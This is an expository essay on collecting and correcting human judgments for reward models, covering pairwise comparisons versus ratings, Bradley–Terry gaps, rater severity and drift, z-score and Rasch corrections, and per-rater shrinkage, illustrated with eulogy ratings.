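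Evidence also suggests that comparisons are more reliable than ratings. In one series of studies on the intensity of emotions, people either gave a number or said which of two cases was more intense and by how much. Scores reconstructed from these graded comparisons had reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.98 (1 is perfect), against 0.82 to 0.87 for the numbers. In research on pop songs, listeners found ranking easier than rating, and their rankings were more consistent when repeated. Annotators agreed poorly when they labeled children's engagement in a game as low, medium or high, but significantly better when they judged relative engagement.

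The result on intensity doesn't quite support the idea that emotions are ordinal by nature, because the reconstructed scores also passed tests for interval structure. This suggests that the distances between intensities of a feeling are meaningful, but that people have trouble expressing them as numbers. Yannakakis and colleagues draw the same conclusion and warn that it may not hold for other dimensions, such as valence.

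Yannakakis and colleagues summarize evidence from video, faces, body movement, speech, music and games, but not from written text. Some of the gain in reliability may also come from asking raters for less detail, because two people can agree more easily on which eulogy was sadder than on a sadness score from 0 to 100. Yannakakis and colleagues accept that this concern is fair and recommend a measure of agreement that can handle different kinds of labels.

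### Order and disagreement together

Switching to comparisons doesn't by itself preserve disagreement. Sethu and colleagues note that a category, a number and an ordinal label are each a single value, so none of them can show how ambiguous an emotion was.

Wu, Barthet and colleagues (2025), in *Emotions as Ambiguity-aware Ordinal Representations*, tried to keep both kinds of information. In their recordings, several annotators had traced an emotion from moment to moment. Researchers usually summarise such traces by their average and spread at each moment, but Wu and colleagues recorded how fast the average and spread were changing. They acknowledge that a rate of change is a quantity rather than a rank. In a variant, they first computed each annotator's rate of change, then took the average and spread of those rates.

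The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about whether annotators agree. Suppose two annotators rate a speaker's arousal at 0.2 and 0.7, and three seconds later at 0.3 and 0.8. They disagree widely about the level but agree that it rose by 0.1.

On French conversations, where annotators traced their ratings within fixed limits, the usual summary (average arousal) scored higher than the rate of change on how closely predictions match exact values (0.759 against 0.726). The rate of change did better on the direction of movement (0.506 against 0.430). On videos of shooter games, where annotators showed their engagement by turning a mouse wheel without limits, the rate of change did better on both exact values (0.250 against 0.055) and direction (0.297 against 0.223).

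Disagreement was harder to predict. For the games, the usual summary predicted much better whether the spread would rise or fall (0.586 against 0.112). The team explains that traces without limits drift apart over time, which makes the spread easy to predict. They also caution that rates of change may poorly suit a task that depends on absolute intensity, as a reward for emotional impact does.

### What a Bradley–Terry gap measures

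Critics often object that comparisons lose information about intensity. Yannakakis and colleagues reply that well-chosen comparison items preserve it, and that a model trained on ranks still outputs a number for each item. A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss does this, but its numbers may not measure intensity.

*S. S. Stevens Revisited*, a note on the psychologist's work, reports that he found paired comparisons to yield only an ordinal scale, just like rating categories. The Bradley–Terry model gets distances from them by assuming a formula for how often raters choose each text. If a share p of choices goes to one text of a pair, the formula gives

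gap = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A share of 60% gives a gap of 0.41, and a share of 95% gives a gap of 2.94, about seven times as large. The gap measures how consistently people choose, but it is weak evidence of how strongly they feel.

Suppose 20 raters compare a eulogy with a copy in which one word is misspelt. Nineteen choose the clean version, though the mistake hardly bothered them. The same raters then compare the eulogy with a joke. Twelve choose the eulogy, which moved them to tears, and eight narrowly prefer the joke. The reward gap is 2.94 in the first comparison and 0.41 in the second, so a slight preference that nearly everyone shares produces a larger gap than a strong preference held by a small majority. The gap also grows faster as agreement approaches 100%. Going from 95% to 99% adds 1.65, while going from 60% to 80% adds only 0.98. If everyone chooses the same text, no finite gap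 fits the data perfectly.

How consistently a rater chooses one text over another is somewhat related to how strongly they prefer it. The model is usually justified by assuming that a rater feels a difference d between two texts, that chance influences such as mood shift this difference a little each time, and that the rater picks whichever text then seems better. If s is the size of these shifts, then under these assumptions the probability of choosing the text the rater generally prefers is σ(d/s), and the gap between the texts' scores is d/s. When s is the same for every pair, the gaps are proportional to the felt differences.

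But s probably varies a great deal. A rater's mood affects two versions of one eulogy in nearly the same way, so it mostly cancels out. With d = 3 and s = 1, the rater picks the better version 95% of the time. Mood matters much more when the choice is between a eulogy and a joke. With d = 12 and s = 30, the rater picks the eulogy only 60% of the time. The felt difference d is four times as large, yet the gap d/s falls from 3 to 0.4.

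Comparisons also lose the overall level of a reaction. Reader 1 rated eulogy A 90, C 36 and B 30. A form that asked for a choice between each pair would record only that Reader 1 preferred A to C, A to B and C to B. It would record the 54-point gap between A and C the same way as the 6-point gap between C and B, as a single choice. A reader who found all three eulogies dull could make the same choices.

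### Ratings and choices for the same answers

The HelpSteer2-Preference data include both ratings and graded preferences for the same answers, so the two can be compared directly. Wang and colleagues found that the difference between two helpfulness ratings correlated strongly with the stated preference (0.90). Of the slight preferences, 58.0% had a rating difference of one point, and 93.4% of the strong preferences had a difference of three or four. Larger rating differences mostly meant stronger preferences, which is good evidence for treating ratings as quantities, at least for helpfulness.

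Even so, ratings were a poor substitute for choices. In early experiments, the team counted the higher-rated answer as the chosen one, and Bradley–Terry models trained on these converted choices did comparatively badly. The team suspects that people who score answers one at a time approach them with different expectations.

Choices may also favor the answer that raters read last. Raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. But the second answers had also received slightly higher ratings, so they may have been better.

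For training, the team compared two ways of using the strength of a preference, m, which runs from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better":

margin loss = −log σ(gap − m)

scaled loss = −m × log σ(gap)

Meta's margin loss treats m as a distance in reward, so a "much better" answer should lead by about three points or more. The scaled loss has the same effect as showing the pair to the model m times. If a "much better" answer currently leads by 2, the margin loss is 1.31, the scaled loss is 0.38 and the plain loss is 0.13.

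On RewardBench, reward models trained with the margin loss scored no higher than those trained with the plain loss, while those trained with the scaled loss scored nearly as high as those trained on helpfulness ratings. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters less than whether training uses all the information the raters gave.

Training on ratings first and then on choices gave the best results on this benchmark, but only with the scaled loss, which uses the strength of each choice. That combination scored 93.7. The second stage was no better than training on ratings alone when it used the plain loss, which ignores strength (92.7), or the margin loss, which uses strength in a different way (93.0). The team then took the change that the scaled-loss stage had made to the model's weights and multiplied it by 1.52, which raised the score to 94.1.

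RewardBench checks only the order of a model's rewards. Any order-preserving change to the rewards would leave its result the same, so the benchmark can't show whether the gaps between rewards are right, even though training a policy depends on those gaps.

The model trained on ratings mostly gives scores between 0 and 4, and a 4 still means a perfectly helpful answer. Further training on choices did not preserve this scale. After the second stage and the extension, the rewards ranged from −33.50 to 2.654, and a developer could interpret them only by comparing answers to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues recommend the model trained on ratings for filtering out weak training examples, where a developer may need an absolute threshold.

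### Between a number and a choice

*Best–worst scaling* gets more information from each set of texts a rater reads. A rater sees, say, four eulogies and picks the most moving and the least moving. These two picks settle five of the six possible pairs, because the most moving eulogy beats the other three and the two in the middle beat the least moving one. The raters in the 2019 GPT-2 experiments, who picked only the best of four, settled three pairs for almost the same amount of reading. A simple score for a text is the number of times raters picked it as best minus the number of times they picked it as worst, divided by the number of times they saw it. A eulogy that appears 12 times, with 7 picks as best and 1 as worst, scores 0.5. Like a Bradley–Terry score, this depends on how often people pick a text, so a text that wins consistently scores highly even if it is only slightly better than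 the others.

A loss can also combine comparisons and ratings. Makantasis (2021), in *AffRankNet+*, trained a model to rank film frames by arousal with a loss of the Bradley–Terry kind, plus a penalty for each score's distance from the annotator's rating. If two frames are rated 8 and 4, widening the gap between their scores always lowers the comparison part of the loss, but the penalty pulls the scores towards 8 and 4. The penalty for each frame is tanh((score − rating)² / τ), which never exceeds 1. With τ = 1, the penalty is 0.76 for a miss of one point and almost exactly 1 for a miss of three, so a single rating far from the model's score can't dominate the loss. A larger τ means less trust in the ratings.

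Models trained with the combined loss ranked frames significantly better than those trained with the comparison loss alone. However, Makantasis derived the comparisons from the ratings, by pairing frames whose ratings were far enough apart. The test therefore shows that discarding the numbers loses useful information, but it doesn't show what would happen if people had compared the frames themselves.

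In graded comparisons, such as those in HelpSteer2-Preference, raters state how strong their preference is. Whether this corrects the misspelling example depends on how training uses the answers. Suppose a developer trains on each of the 20 choices separately with the scaled loss, which gives "much better" three times the weight of "slightly better". The twelve raters in tears choose "much better" and the eight who narrowly preferred the joke choose "slightly better", so the weighted totals are 36 and 8, and the gap between eulogy and joke rises from 0.41 to 1.50. The misspelling still has 19 slight preferences against 1, so its gap stays at 2.94.

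The developer could instead train the gap to match the average grade, counting a preference for the other text as negative. The gap would then be 0.9 for the misspelling and 1.4 for the eulogy over the joke, so the larger felt difference gets the larger gap. But averaging assumes that "much better" is worth exactly three times as much as "slightly better", even though the grades are only ordered categories.

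## How raters use a scale differently, and how to correct for it

One rater may often say "much better" while another almost never does, and raters can differ in the same way when they give numbers. Reader 3's scores for the three eulogies average 66 and Reader 1's average 52, but Reader 3 may just be used to giving higher numbers, so the gap doesn't show that eulogies move Reader 3 more.

### Severity and centrality

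*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) takes terms that researchers in educational testing use for graders' habits and applies them to people who rate the output of language models. *Severity*, the opposite of leniency, is a rater's tendency to score low whatever the quality of the text. *Centrality*, the opposite of extremity, is a tendency to stay in the middle of the scale, for instance by using only 3, 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 7.

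If a severe rater happens to read most of one model's eulogies, that model looks worse than it is. A rater who keeps to the middle of the scale gives good and bad eulogies similar scores, so raters who use the whole scale have more influence on the average.

Training and clear instructions don't remove these habits entirely. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, had professional translators mark errors in machine translations and converted the marks into scores. Two raters who judged the same translations produced clearly different distributions of scores. After looking through the data, the team suspects that raters often disagreed about whether an error was minor or major. Crowdworkers in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) tended to avoid 1 and 5 on a five-point scale, and avoided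 them more when scoring several criteria together.

A plain choice between two eulogies avoids both habits, since a rater can't be severe towards both. Graded choices let centrality back in.

### Drift within one rater

*Drift* is a change in one rater's scoring habits during the work. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) describes an experiment in which 240 crowdworkers scored the same five items, with two workers for each of the 120 possible orders. The two weakest items got lower scores the later they appeared, and the best item got somewhat higher ones. The workers' centrality, or tendency to score near the middle of the scale, therefore fell as they went on, probably because they held back at first in case something more extreme followed.

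The texts a rater has just read also affect their scores, as adaptation-level theory predicts. One annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, they tended to score the next ones as less subjective than they otherwise might have.

Fatigue can also show in a rater's labels. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators through seven batches of texts. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 texts at first to 1.7–1.9 by the last batches. For two of the three, long runs became more common in the batches where agreement fell most steeply, which suggests that these annotators were no longer thinking much about each text.

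A developer can check whether a rater's standard has drifted by hiding texts the rater has already judged among new ones. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, did this with two annotators who labelled examples as annoying or not. Of 80 hidden repeats, one annotator gave 61 the same label as before, and the other gave 67 the same label. One of the annotators found 5.6% of the examples from 2026 annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so this annotator's threshold seems to have moved between days.

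Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues (2019), in *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering on Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations*, tested whether the order in which raters hear clips affects their ratings. They recorded 28 people talking about subjects such as their greatest accomplishment, cut the recordings into clips, and had eight crowdworkers rate each clip for valence and arousal. Some workers heard clips from different speakers in random order, while others heard the clips of one monologue in sequence. Those who heard the clips in sequence rated valence about a tenth of a point higher on average (5.39 against 5.26 for recordings made after the speakers' exams, and 5.36 against 5.27 for those made during them).

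These differences are small, and they aren't purely drift, because workers who have heard the start of a story understand the rest better. Although agreement between raters is a common check on quality, the workers who agreed more with one another gave ratings further from what the speakers reported about themselves. These workers heard the clips in random order, while the others heard them in sequence.

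Unrelated eulogies don't form a continuous story, so a developer can shuffle them without losing anything. Order still affects each person's ratings. In *Knowing Your Annotator*, Barthet, Trivedi and colleagues (2023) shuffled 30 gameplay videos for each annotator and point out that one person may see a video while still learning the task and another may see it when already tired. Shuffling spreads such errors over all the texts, and averaging over many raters then reduces them.

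### When many raters shift together

Averaging ratings doesn't help if raters shift in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes a framework for detecting such shifts. It defines a *rater state shift* as a systematic and lasting change in a rater's state, which includes mood and attention. Weeks of reading distressing material could cause one. A shift that changes the recorded choices is called a *rater state confound*.

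Suppose a fraction f of comparisons come from raters in a shifted state, which raises their probability of choosing the more comforting of two texts by δ. The overall probability of choosing the comforting text then rises by f × δ, however many raters there are. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a pair that would have split 50 to 50 splits 53 to 47, and the Bradley–Terry model scores the comforting text 0.12 higher than the other.

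Shared working conditions also make the size of the shift harder to estimate. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgments within a group correlate at 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these values for illustration. They say they have no direct evidence of such a shift among raters who compare model outputs, and that the evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation. The hypothesis seems most worth testing for emotional impact, since a rater's mood is more likely to affect how moving they find a eulogy than whether they judge a date in it to be correct.

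A developer who knows which rater made each choice, and when, can look for preferences that change within a session or for many raters at once. The corrections described below wouldn't remove such a change, because they adjust for how high a rater's scores are or how widely they spread, while the change affects which texts the rater prefers.

### Subtracting each rater's mean

The simplest correction for severity is to subtract a rater's average from each of their scores. Reader 1's average is 52, so their 90 for Eulogy A becomes +38.

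Before this correction, the eulogies average 66.7 for A, 52.7 for B and 52.3 for C. Afterwards they average +9.4, −4.6 and −4.9. The correction lowers every average by the same 57.2 points, so the order and the gaps are unchanged. This always happens when every rater scores every text.

The correction matters when raters read different texts. Suppose a lenient rater would always score a text 20 points higher than a severe one, and each reads two of three texts.

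| | Lenient rater | Severe rater | Raw mean | Mean after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 70 | 50 | 60 | +1.25 |
| Joke | 60 | not read | 60 | −5 |
| Poem | not read | 55 | 55 | +2.5 |

The lenient rater would have given the poem 75, so the poem should come first, then the letter, then the joke. The raw means put the poem last because only the severe rater read it. Subtracting each rater's mean (65 and 52.5) from their scores restores the right order.

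The gaps are still wrong. The poem should lead the letter by 5 points but leads by only 1.25. The severe rater happened to read better texts, which raised that rater's mean, so the two raters' means differ by only 12.5 points even though their severity differs by 20.

Subtracting each rater's average can also put texts in the wrong order. Suppose one rater gives two fine eulogies 80 and 90, and an equally severe rater gives two poor ones 30 and 40. Subtraction turns both pairs into −5 and +5, so the better of the poor eulogies now scores higher than one of the fine ones. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) likewise notes that an image rater with an unusual average may have judged an unusual batch correctly.

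Having raters score some of the same texts solves this problem. Both raters in the table read the letter, and their scores for it differ by 20. Adding 20 to all the severe rater's scores gives 75 for the poem, 70 for the letter and 60 for the joke, which is the right order with the right gaps. Real ratings are noisy, so one shared text is too few. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per text, and warn that this isn't enough if one group of raters never shares a text with another.

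Riley and colleagues recommend a simpler precaution, which is to have one rater score every system's translation of the same document. A severe rater then lowers every system's score, and a rater with strong tastes about that kind of document applies them to every system. For eulogies, this would mean giving one rater all the versions written for the same bus driver.

Their scores count errors from zero, so the team scales each rater's scores by a separate constant to give all raters the same mean. This assumes that the raters deserve equal trust. The team also tried dropping this assumption and giving more weight to raters who mark more errors, because a rater who finds many errors may be thorough rather than harsh.

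### Correcting for spread

Subtracting means does nothing about centrality. A *z-score* corrects for both habits. For each score s of a rater with mean μ and standard deviation σ (the typical distance of that rater's scores from their mean),

z = (s − μ) / σ.

Reader 1 has a mean of 52 and a standard deviation of 27.0, so the 90 for Eulogy A becomes (90 − 52) / 27.0 = 1.41. Reader 2's 60 for Eulogy B also becomes 1.41, because Reader 2's standard deviation is only 4.5. The average z-scores are −0.27 for A, +0.35 for B and −0.09 for C, so B now ranks first and A last.

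Reader 1's three scores follow the same pattern as Reader 2's, except that A and B are swapped and the gaps between scores are six times as large. Z-scores remove the difference in spread, so the two readers' preferences between A and B cancel out, and Reader 3's preference for B decides the result.

*Min–max normalisation* rescales each rater's scores so that their lowest becomes 0 and their highest becomes 1. It suits data without fixed limits, such as the traces that Barthet and colleagues' annotators made with a mouse wheel to record how engaging a video game was. Reader 2's scores of 50, 60 and 51 become 0, 1 and 0.1.

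Replacing scores with *ranks* goes furthest. Each reader's favourite gets 3, the next text 2 and the last 1, whatever the distances between them.

| | Eulogy A | Eulogy B | Eulogy C | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw mean | 66.7 | 52.7 | 52.3 | A |
| Mean subtracted | +9.4 | −4.6 | −4.9 | A |
| Z-score | −0.27 | +0.35 | −0.09 | B |
| Min–max | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.40 | B |
| Rank (3 is best) | 1.67 | 2.00 | 2.33 | C |

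Each eulogy comes first under at least one method. The methods differ in how much weight they give Reader 1's 54-point gap between A and C. Which method to use depends on whether that gap reflects Reader 1's habit in using the scale or a strong feeling, and we can't tell which from the scores.

A small change in one score can also affect average ranks more than z-scores. C wins by rank only because Reader 2 scored it one point above A. If Reader 2 had given C 49 instead of 51, all three eulogies would have an average rank of 2. The z-scores would barely change, and B would still win by z-score.

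On the other hand, z-scores and min–max depend on what else a rater has read. Suppose Reader 2 also reads a very bad eulogy and gives it 10. Reader 2's opinion of the first three hasn't changed, but their scores now lie close together at the top of a wider range. Under min–max, A's score from Reader 2 rises from 0 to 0.8. Eulogy C replaces B in first place under both methods, with average z-scores of 0.13 for A, 0.18 for B and 0.25 for C. Reader 2's ranks among the original three don't change. A rater who gives every text the same score has a standard deviation of zero, so their z-scores can't be calculated.

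Z-scores also ignore which answers belong to the same prompt, a limitation that *ELQA* (2022) notes when using them to compare answers to questions about English. If a rater scores eulogies for a child and for a distant colleague, even a clumsy eulogy for the child may get a high z-score. The comparison that usually matters for training is with other eulogies for the same child.

Riley and colleagues tested normalisation on nearly 140,000 ratings by simulating many studies from the data and checking how often two studies ranked the translation systems consistently. They recommend z-scores only weakly, because z-scores helped most in studies that didn't follow their advice on assigning texts to raters. *TangoFlux* (2024), which introduced an audio generator of the same name, computed z-scores for each annotator but still considered the result noisy, and also reported ranks and a score based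 on pairwise comparisons.

### The many-facet Rasch model

Z-scores treat ratings as quantities. The *many-facet Rasch model* treats them as ordered categories, and it estimates the quality of the texts and the habits of the raters together. It gives the odds that a rater chooses category k over the category just below it. In the version that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use,

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

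where

- θ is the quality of the text,
- δ is the difficulty of the criterion (a text may find it harder to score well on accuracy than on clarity),
- ρ is the severity of the rater, and
- τ_k is a threshold that describes how reluctant this rater is to move up from category k−1 to k.

For a text with θ = 1, a criterion with δ = 0 and a threshold of 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.5 for a rater with ρ = 0, who therefore picks the higher of the two categories 62% of the time. For a severe rater with ρ = 1, it is −0.5, and the rater picks the higher category 38% of the time. An analyst fits the model by finding values of all these terms that match the ratings well, which works only if the raters score some of the same texts. The nine eulogy scores are far too few to fit the model on a scale with 101 categories.

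Each rater has their own thresholds here, so the model can represent centrality as well as severity. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a simpler version in which all raters share one set of thresholds, so it can adjust only for severity.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish seem to contradict themselves about the thresholds of central raters, who avoid the ends of the scale. They write that these raters have closely spaced thresholds, but they also measure centrality by the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds, with a larger value indicating more centrality, which implies that central raters have widely spaced thresholds.

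The table shows the formula's probability that a rater chooses each of three categories when θ − δ − ρ is 0.

| Thresholds | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 and 2 | 11% | 79% | 11% |
| −0.2 and 0.2 | 31% | 38% | 31% |
| 2 and −2 | 47% | 6% | 47% |

The rater with widely spaced thresholds stays in the middle of the scale, so the second statement is correct for this formula. The study's analysis relies on that statement.

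The standard deviation can still mislead, because it ignores the order of the thresholds. Those in the last row are as far apart as those in the first, but in reverse order, which describes a rater who almost never uses the middle category. Such problems occur in practice. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses a set of hate-speech ratings whose creators reduced one question from five possible answers to two because the thresholds didn't work properly for human raters.

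### Rasch scores for 19 summarisers

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to ratings OpenAI published with its 2020 research on summaries. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including human writers and a program that copied the first three sentences of each article.

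Raters who scored the same summary agreed only moderately. The study measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. These values are low partly because raters often gave the top score of 7, which left little variation for them to agree about. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also stood out for centrality, the tendency to overuse the middle of the scale.

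A model called T5 had the highest raw average of the trained models, followed by a model trained on human-written summaries and then one trained with human feedback. The Rasch estimates ranked two human-feedback models first, ahead of the other models and the human writers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some systems had looked good only because lenient raters scored them.

That conclusion is doubtful. Part of the change in ranking did not come from correcting for raters, because a related statistical model without rater terms already moved one human-feedback model up a place. Also, most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they read. A severe rater therefore lowers every system's average about equally, so severity alone shouldn't change the ranking much, just as subtracting each rater's mean leaves the order of the eulogies unchanged.

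The most serious doubt is about the zero point. The study fits a separate model for each of the 19 systems. The formula contains only the difference θ − ρ, so adding 1 to every text's quality and every rater's severity doesn't change the predictions. An analyst has to set the zero point by convention, for example by making the raters' average severity zero.

Suppose that systems X and Y are equally good, with θ = 1 for all their summaries. X's two raters have severities of 0 and 1, and Y's have severities of 0 and −1. If we fit a separate model for each system and set the average severity in each to zero, X's severities become −0.5 and 0.5, and its estimated quality becomes 0.5. Y's severities become 0.5 and −0.5, and its estimated quality becomes 1.5. Y now looks one point better because its raters were more lenient, which is the error the model should remove.

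An analyst can correct this by linking the two models through the rater who scored both systems. This rater has a severity of 0, but appears as −0.5 in one model and 0.5 in the other. Lowering all of Y's values by 1 makes the rater equally severe in both, and both systems then have a quality of 0.5. Sachdeva and Boudol similarly compare a scale fitted to human ratings with one fitted to language models' ratings by shifting one scale until a shared survey question is equally difficult on both. In other analyses, they fix the texts' scores at the values from the human ratings before estimating the language models' severity.

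Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe no such step. They tried a single model with the system as an extra term but couldn't estimate it. Their new ranking may therefore depend partly on 19 different zero points. They call the results a proof of concept. The results show that a ranking can depend on the scoring method, but they are weak evidence that the human-feedback models wrote the best summaries.

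### Shrinking each rater's correction

Every correction so far requires enough ratings from each rater. A rater who has scored only three eulogies may look severe by chance, and correcting for that would add error. The usual remedy is *shrinkage*, which pulls an estimate based on few ratings towards the group's average.

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026), a single-author workshop paper, applies per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage to reward models. The method leaves the reward model unchanged and estimates how each rater would translate the model's output into a score.

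1. Train one reward model on the comparisons of many raters.
2. For each rater, fit a straight line: score = slope × reward + offset. A lenient rater has a high offset. A central rater has a small slope, because their scores rise little as the reward rises.
3. Estimate τ², the variance of the raters' true offsets. To do this, take the variance of the fitted offsets and subtract the part that noise alone would produce. If the result is negative, use zero. Do the same for the slopes.
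4. Give each rater's own estimate the weight ω = τ² / (τ² + V), where V is the noise variance of that estimate, and give the group's average the weight 1 − ω.

Suppose a rater's fitted offset is 20 points above the group's average, with V = 300 and τ² = 100. Then ω is 100/400, or 0.25, and the method uses an offset of +5. V falls as the rater supplies more ratings. With six times as many ratings, V would be 50, ω would be 0.67 and the offset would be +13.

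Raj's main test uses PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries scored language models' answers from 0 to 100. The estimated τ² for offsets is 115.7, and individual scores typically fall 23.5 points from the common line. At these values, a rater with six ratings has an ω of about 0.56, so an offset of +20 would shrink to about +11.

The test covered 1,394 raters and measured the typical error in predicting scores that Raj had left out when fitting the lines.

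| Method | Typical error (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| One line for all raters | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 |

Shrinkage reduces the error by 8.58% compared with a single line for all raters. Most of that reduction comes from giving each rater a separate line, rather than from the shrinkage itself. The typical error is still 23 points.

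The improvement also depends little on the reward model. Shrinking only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, about 87% of the full gain. This kind of gain appears even when the rewards are randomly reassigned and so contain no information about the answers. The method therefore mostly learns which raters give high scores and which give low ones. On a second dataset, of harmfulness ratings for answers, correcting only offsets or only slopes made predictions worse, while correcting both reduced the error by 9.66%.

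These habits seem fairly stable over time. When Raj fitted the lines on each person's earlier scores and tested them on later ones, the gain on PRISM was still 7.55%. A rater's age, gender, region, education, politics and English fluency can't replace their own scores, because only gender was reliably related to the offsets, and it explained less than 2% of their variation.

The method made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. Its effects varied most among people with few ratings, whom shrinkage pulls hardest towards the average. With about three ratings per person, the method did worse than a single line for everybody. It did better from five ratings, while separate lines without shrinkage needed 20 to match the single line. Raj recommends checking how the method affects raters from minorities, who may have supplied fewer ratings. The method also gained only 0.47% on a dataset of graded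 comparisons on a five-point scale, where its assumption that raters' habits follow a bell curve fails.

The method failed badly in one test with other base models. That test used HelpSteer2 ratings, which don't identify individual raters, so Raj treated the five criteria, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they were five raters. With reward models trained on coherence, the method reduced the error in predicted coherence by 42% for Phi-3-medium but increased it by 171% for Llama-3-8B and by 110% for Yi-1.5-34B. The result for Mistral-Small was inconclusive.

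The two reward models that failed gave nearly the same output for every answer. That makes a slope hard to estimate, because its V equals the noise variance divided by the product of the number of ratings and the variance of the rewards. Raj doesn't claim that this caused the failures. After training on verbosity instead, all four models showed gains of 42% to 43% on coherence. The failures are weak evidence against correcting human raters this way, because they involved criteria rather than people, and reward models from three families all showed gains on PRISM. But a developer would still have to test the method on each new reward model.

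PEBS can't change which of two texts a rater is predicted to prefer if the rater's slope is positive, because the text with the higher reward then also gets the higher predicted score, whatever the offset. The share of pairs that the reward model orders as the rater did was 0.6834 both with a single line for everybody and with shrinkage. One of the 1,394 raters had a slightly negative slope, which made no difference to the result. Averaging the predictions of many raters doesn't change the order either, because the average of rising lines is also a rising line.

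Raj reports that relabeling the training pairs with the corrected rewards, and then training a new model on them, raised pair accuracy by 8.81 points for one model and 12.90 for another. It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the correction, because for any one rater with a positive slope, the corrected rewards order every pair the same way as the uncorrected ones.

With the eulogies, shrinkage can reverse a reader's preference. Suppose a reward model has learned the raw averages, so A gets the highest reward. Fitting a line to each reader's scores gives slopes of 4.0 for Reader 1, −0.4 for Reader 2 and −0.6 for Reader 3, with an average of 1. The negative slopes correctly show that Readers 2 and 3 liked A least. With ω at 0.5, shrinkage changes their slopes to 0.3 and 0.2, so the method predicts that both readers like A most.

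## What normalisation assumes about other people's feelings

Shrinking Reader 1's 60-point span to match the 10-point spans of Readers 2 and 3 is sensible if Reader 1 just uses a wider range of numbers for the same feelings. But if the eulogies affected Reader 1 far more than they affected the other two, the rescaling discards most of the strength of Reader 1's reaction.

### Two explanations for the same scores

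Suppose readers turn feelings into scores by a simple formula,

score = a × feeling + b

where a is the number of points a reader adds for each extra unit of feeling, and b shifts all of that reader's scores up or down. For Readers 2 and 3, let a be 1 and b be 0, so that their scores equal their feelings. Reader 1's scores of 90, 30 and 36 then have at least two explanations. Reader 1 may use the scale as the others do, in which case the feelings were also 90, 30 and 36. Or the feelings may have been 60, 50 and 51, with a = 6 and b = −270. For Eulogy A, 6 × 60 − 270 is 90, and the other two scores also come out right.

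The two explanations favour different eulogies. The table gives the average feeling of the three readers under each.

| | Eulogy A | Eulogy B | Eulogy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 feels more | 66.7 | 52.7 | 52.3 |
| Reader 1 uses bigger numbers | 56.7 | 59.3 | 57.3 |

In between, Eulogy A has the highest average feeling if Reader 1's feelings really span more than 18 points, and B does if they span less. Eulogy C, which had the best average rank, never has the highest average feeling.

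Collecting more scores from Reader 1 wouldn't help. If we double all of Reader 1's feelings and halve a, every score stays the same, however many eulogies Reader 1 has rated. The economist Jevons (1879) wrote in *The Theory of Political Economy* that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another, and that nobody could discover this if the ratio were the same "in all directions". Jevons thought his theory of markets didn't need to compare different people's feelings, because a buyer only weighs their own feelings against one another. But a developer who averages several readers' scores does need that comparison.

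Comparisons have the same weakness. A Bradley–Terry gap depends on the felt difference divided by the size of the chance shifts in the rater's judgment, so doubling both leaves the choices unchanged. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that pooled choices can't even show which of two answers people value more on average. Suppose a third of readers prefer a eulogy to a joke by 4 units and the rest prefer the joke by 1.05. If each reader chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, the eulogy wins half the time, just as it would if nobody had a preference, even though these readers value the eulogy 0.63 units more on average.

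### What each method takes for granted

Under the formula above, the standard deviation of a reader's scores is a times the standard deviation of their feelings. Dividing by it therefore removes a, and subtracting the mean removes b. This leaves

z = (feeling − the reader's mean feeling) / standard deviation of the reader's feelings.

Averaging z-scores gives the same order as averaging feelings if everyone's feelings vary equally over the texts they rated. Min–max scaling divides by the distance between a reader's strongest and weakest feelings, so that distance must be the same for everyone. Raw means keep each reader's multiplier a and offset b, so they assume that everyone uses the scale in the same way. If everyone rates every text, only a has to be the same. Average ranks assume that every step from one text to the next is equally large, both within a reader and between readers.

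These assumptions cause problems when some readers are unusual, such as one who is almost never moved by anything or one who buried a parent last month.

| | Eulogy A | Eulogy B | Eulogy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmoved reader | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Bereaved reader | 98 | 38 | 38 |

Both readers get z-scores of +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, and both get 1, 0 and 0 under min–max. One point from somebody who hardly noticed a difference therefore counts as much as 60 points from somebody in tears. Raw means have the opposite problem, because the bereaved reader's preference for A counts 60 times as much as the unmoved reader's, even if the only cause was that A mentioned a hospital.

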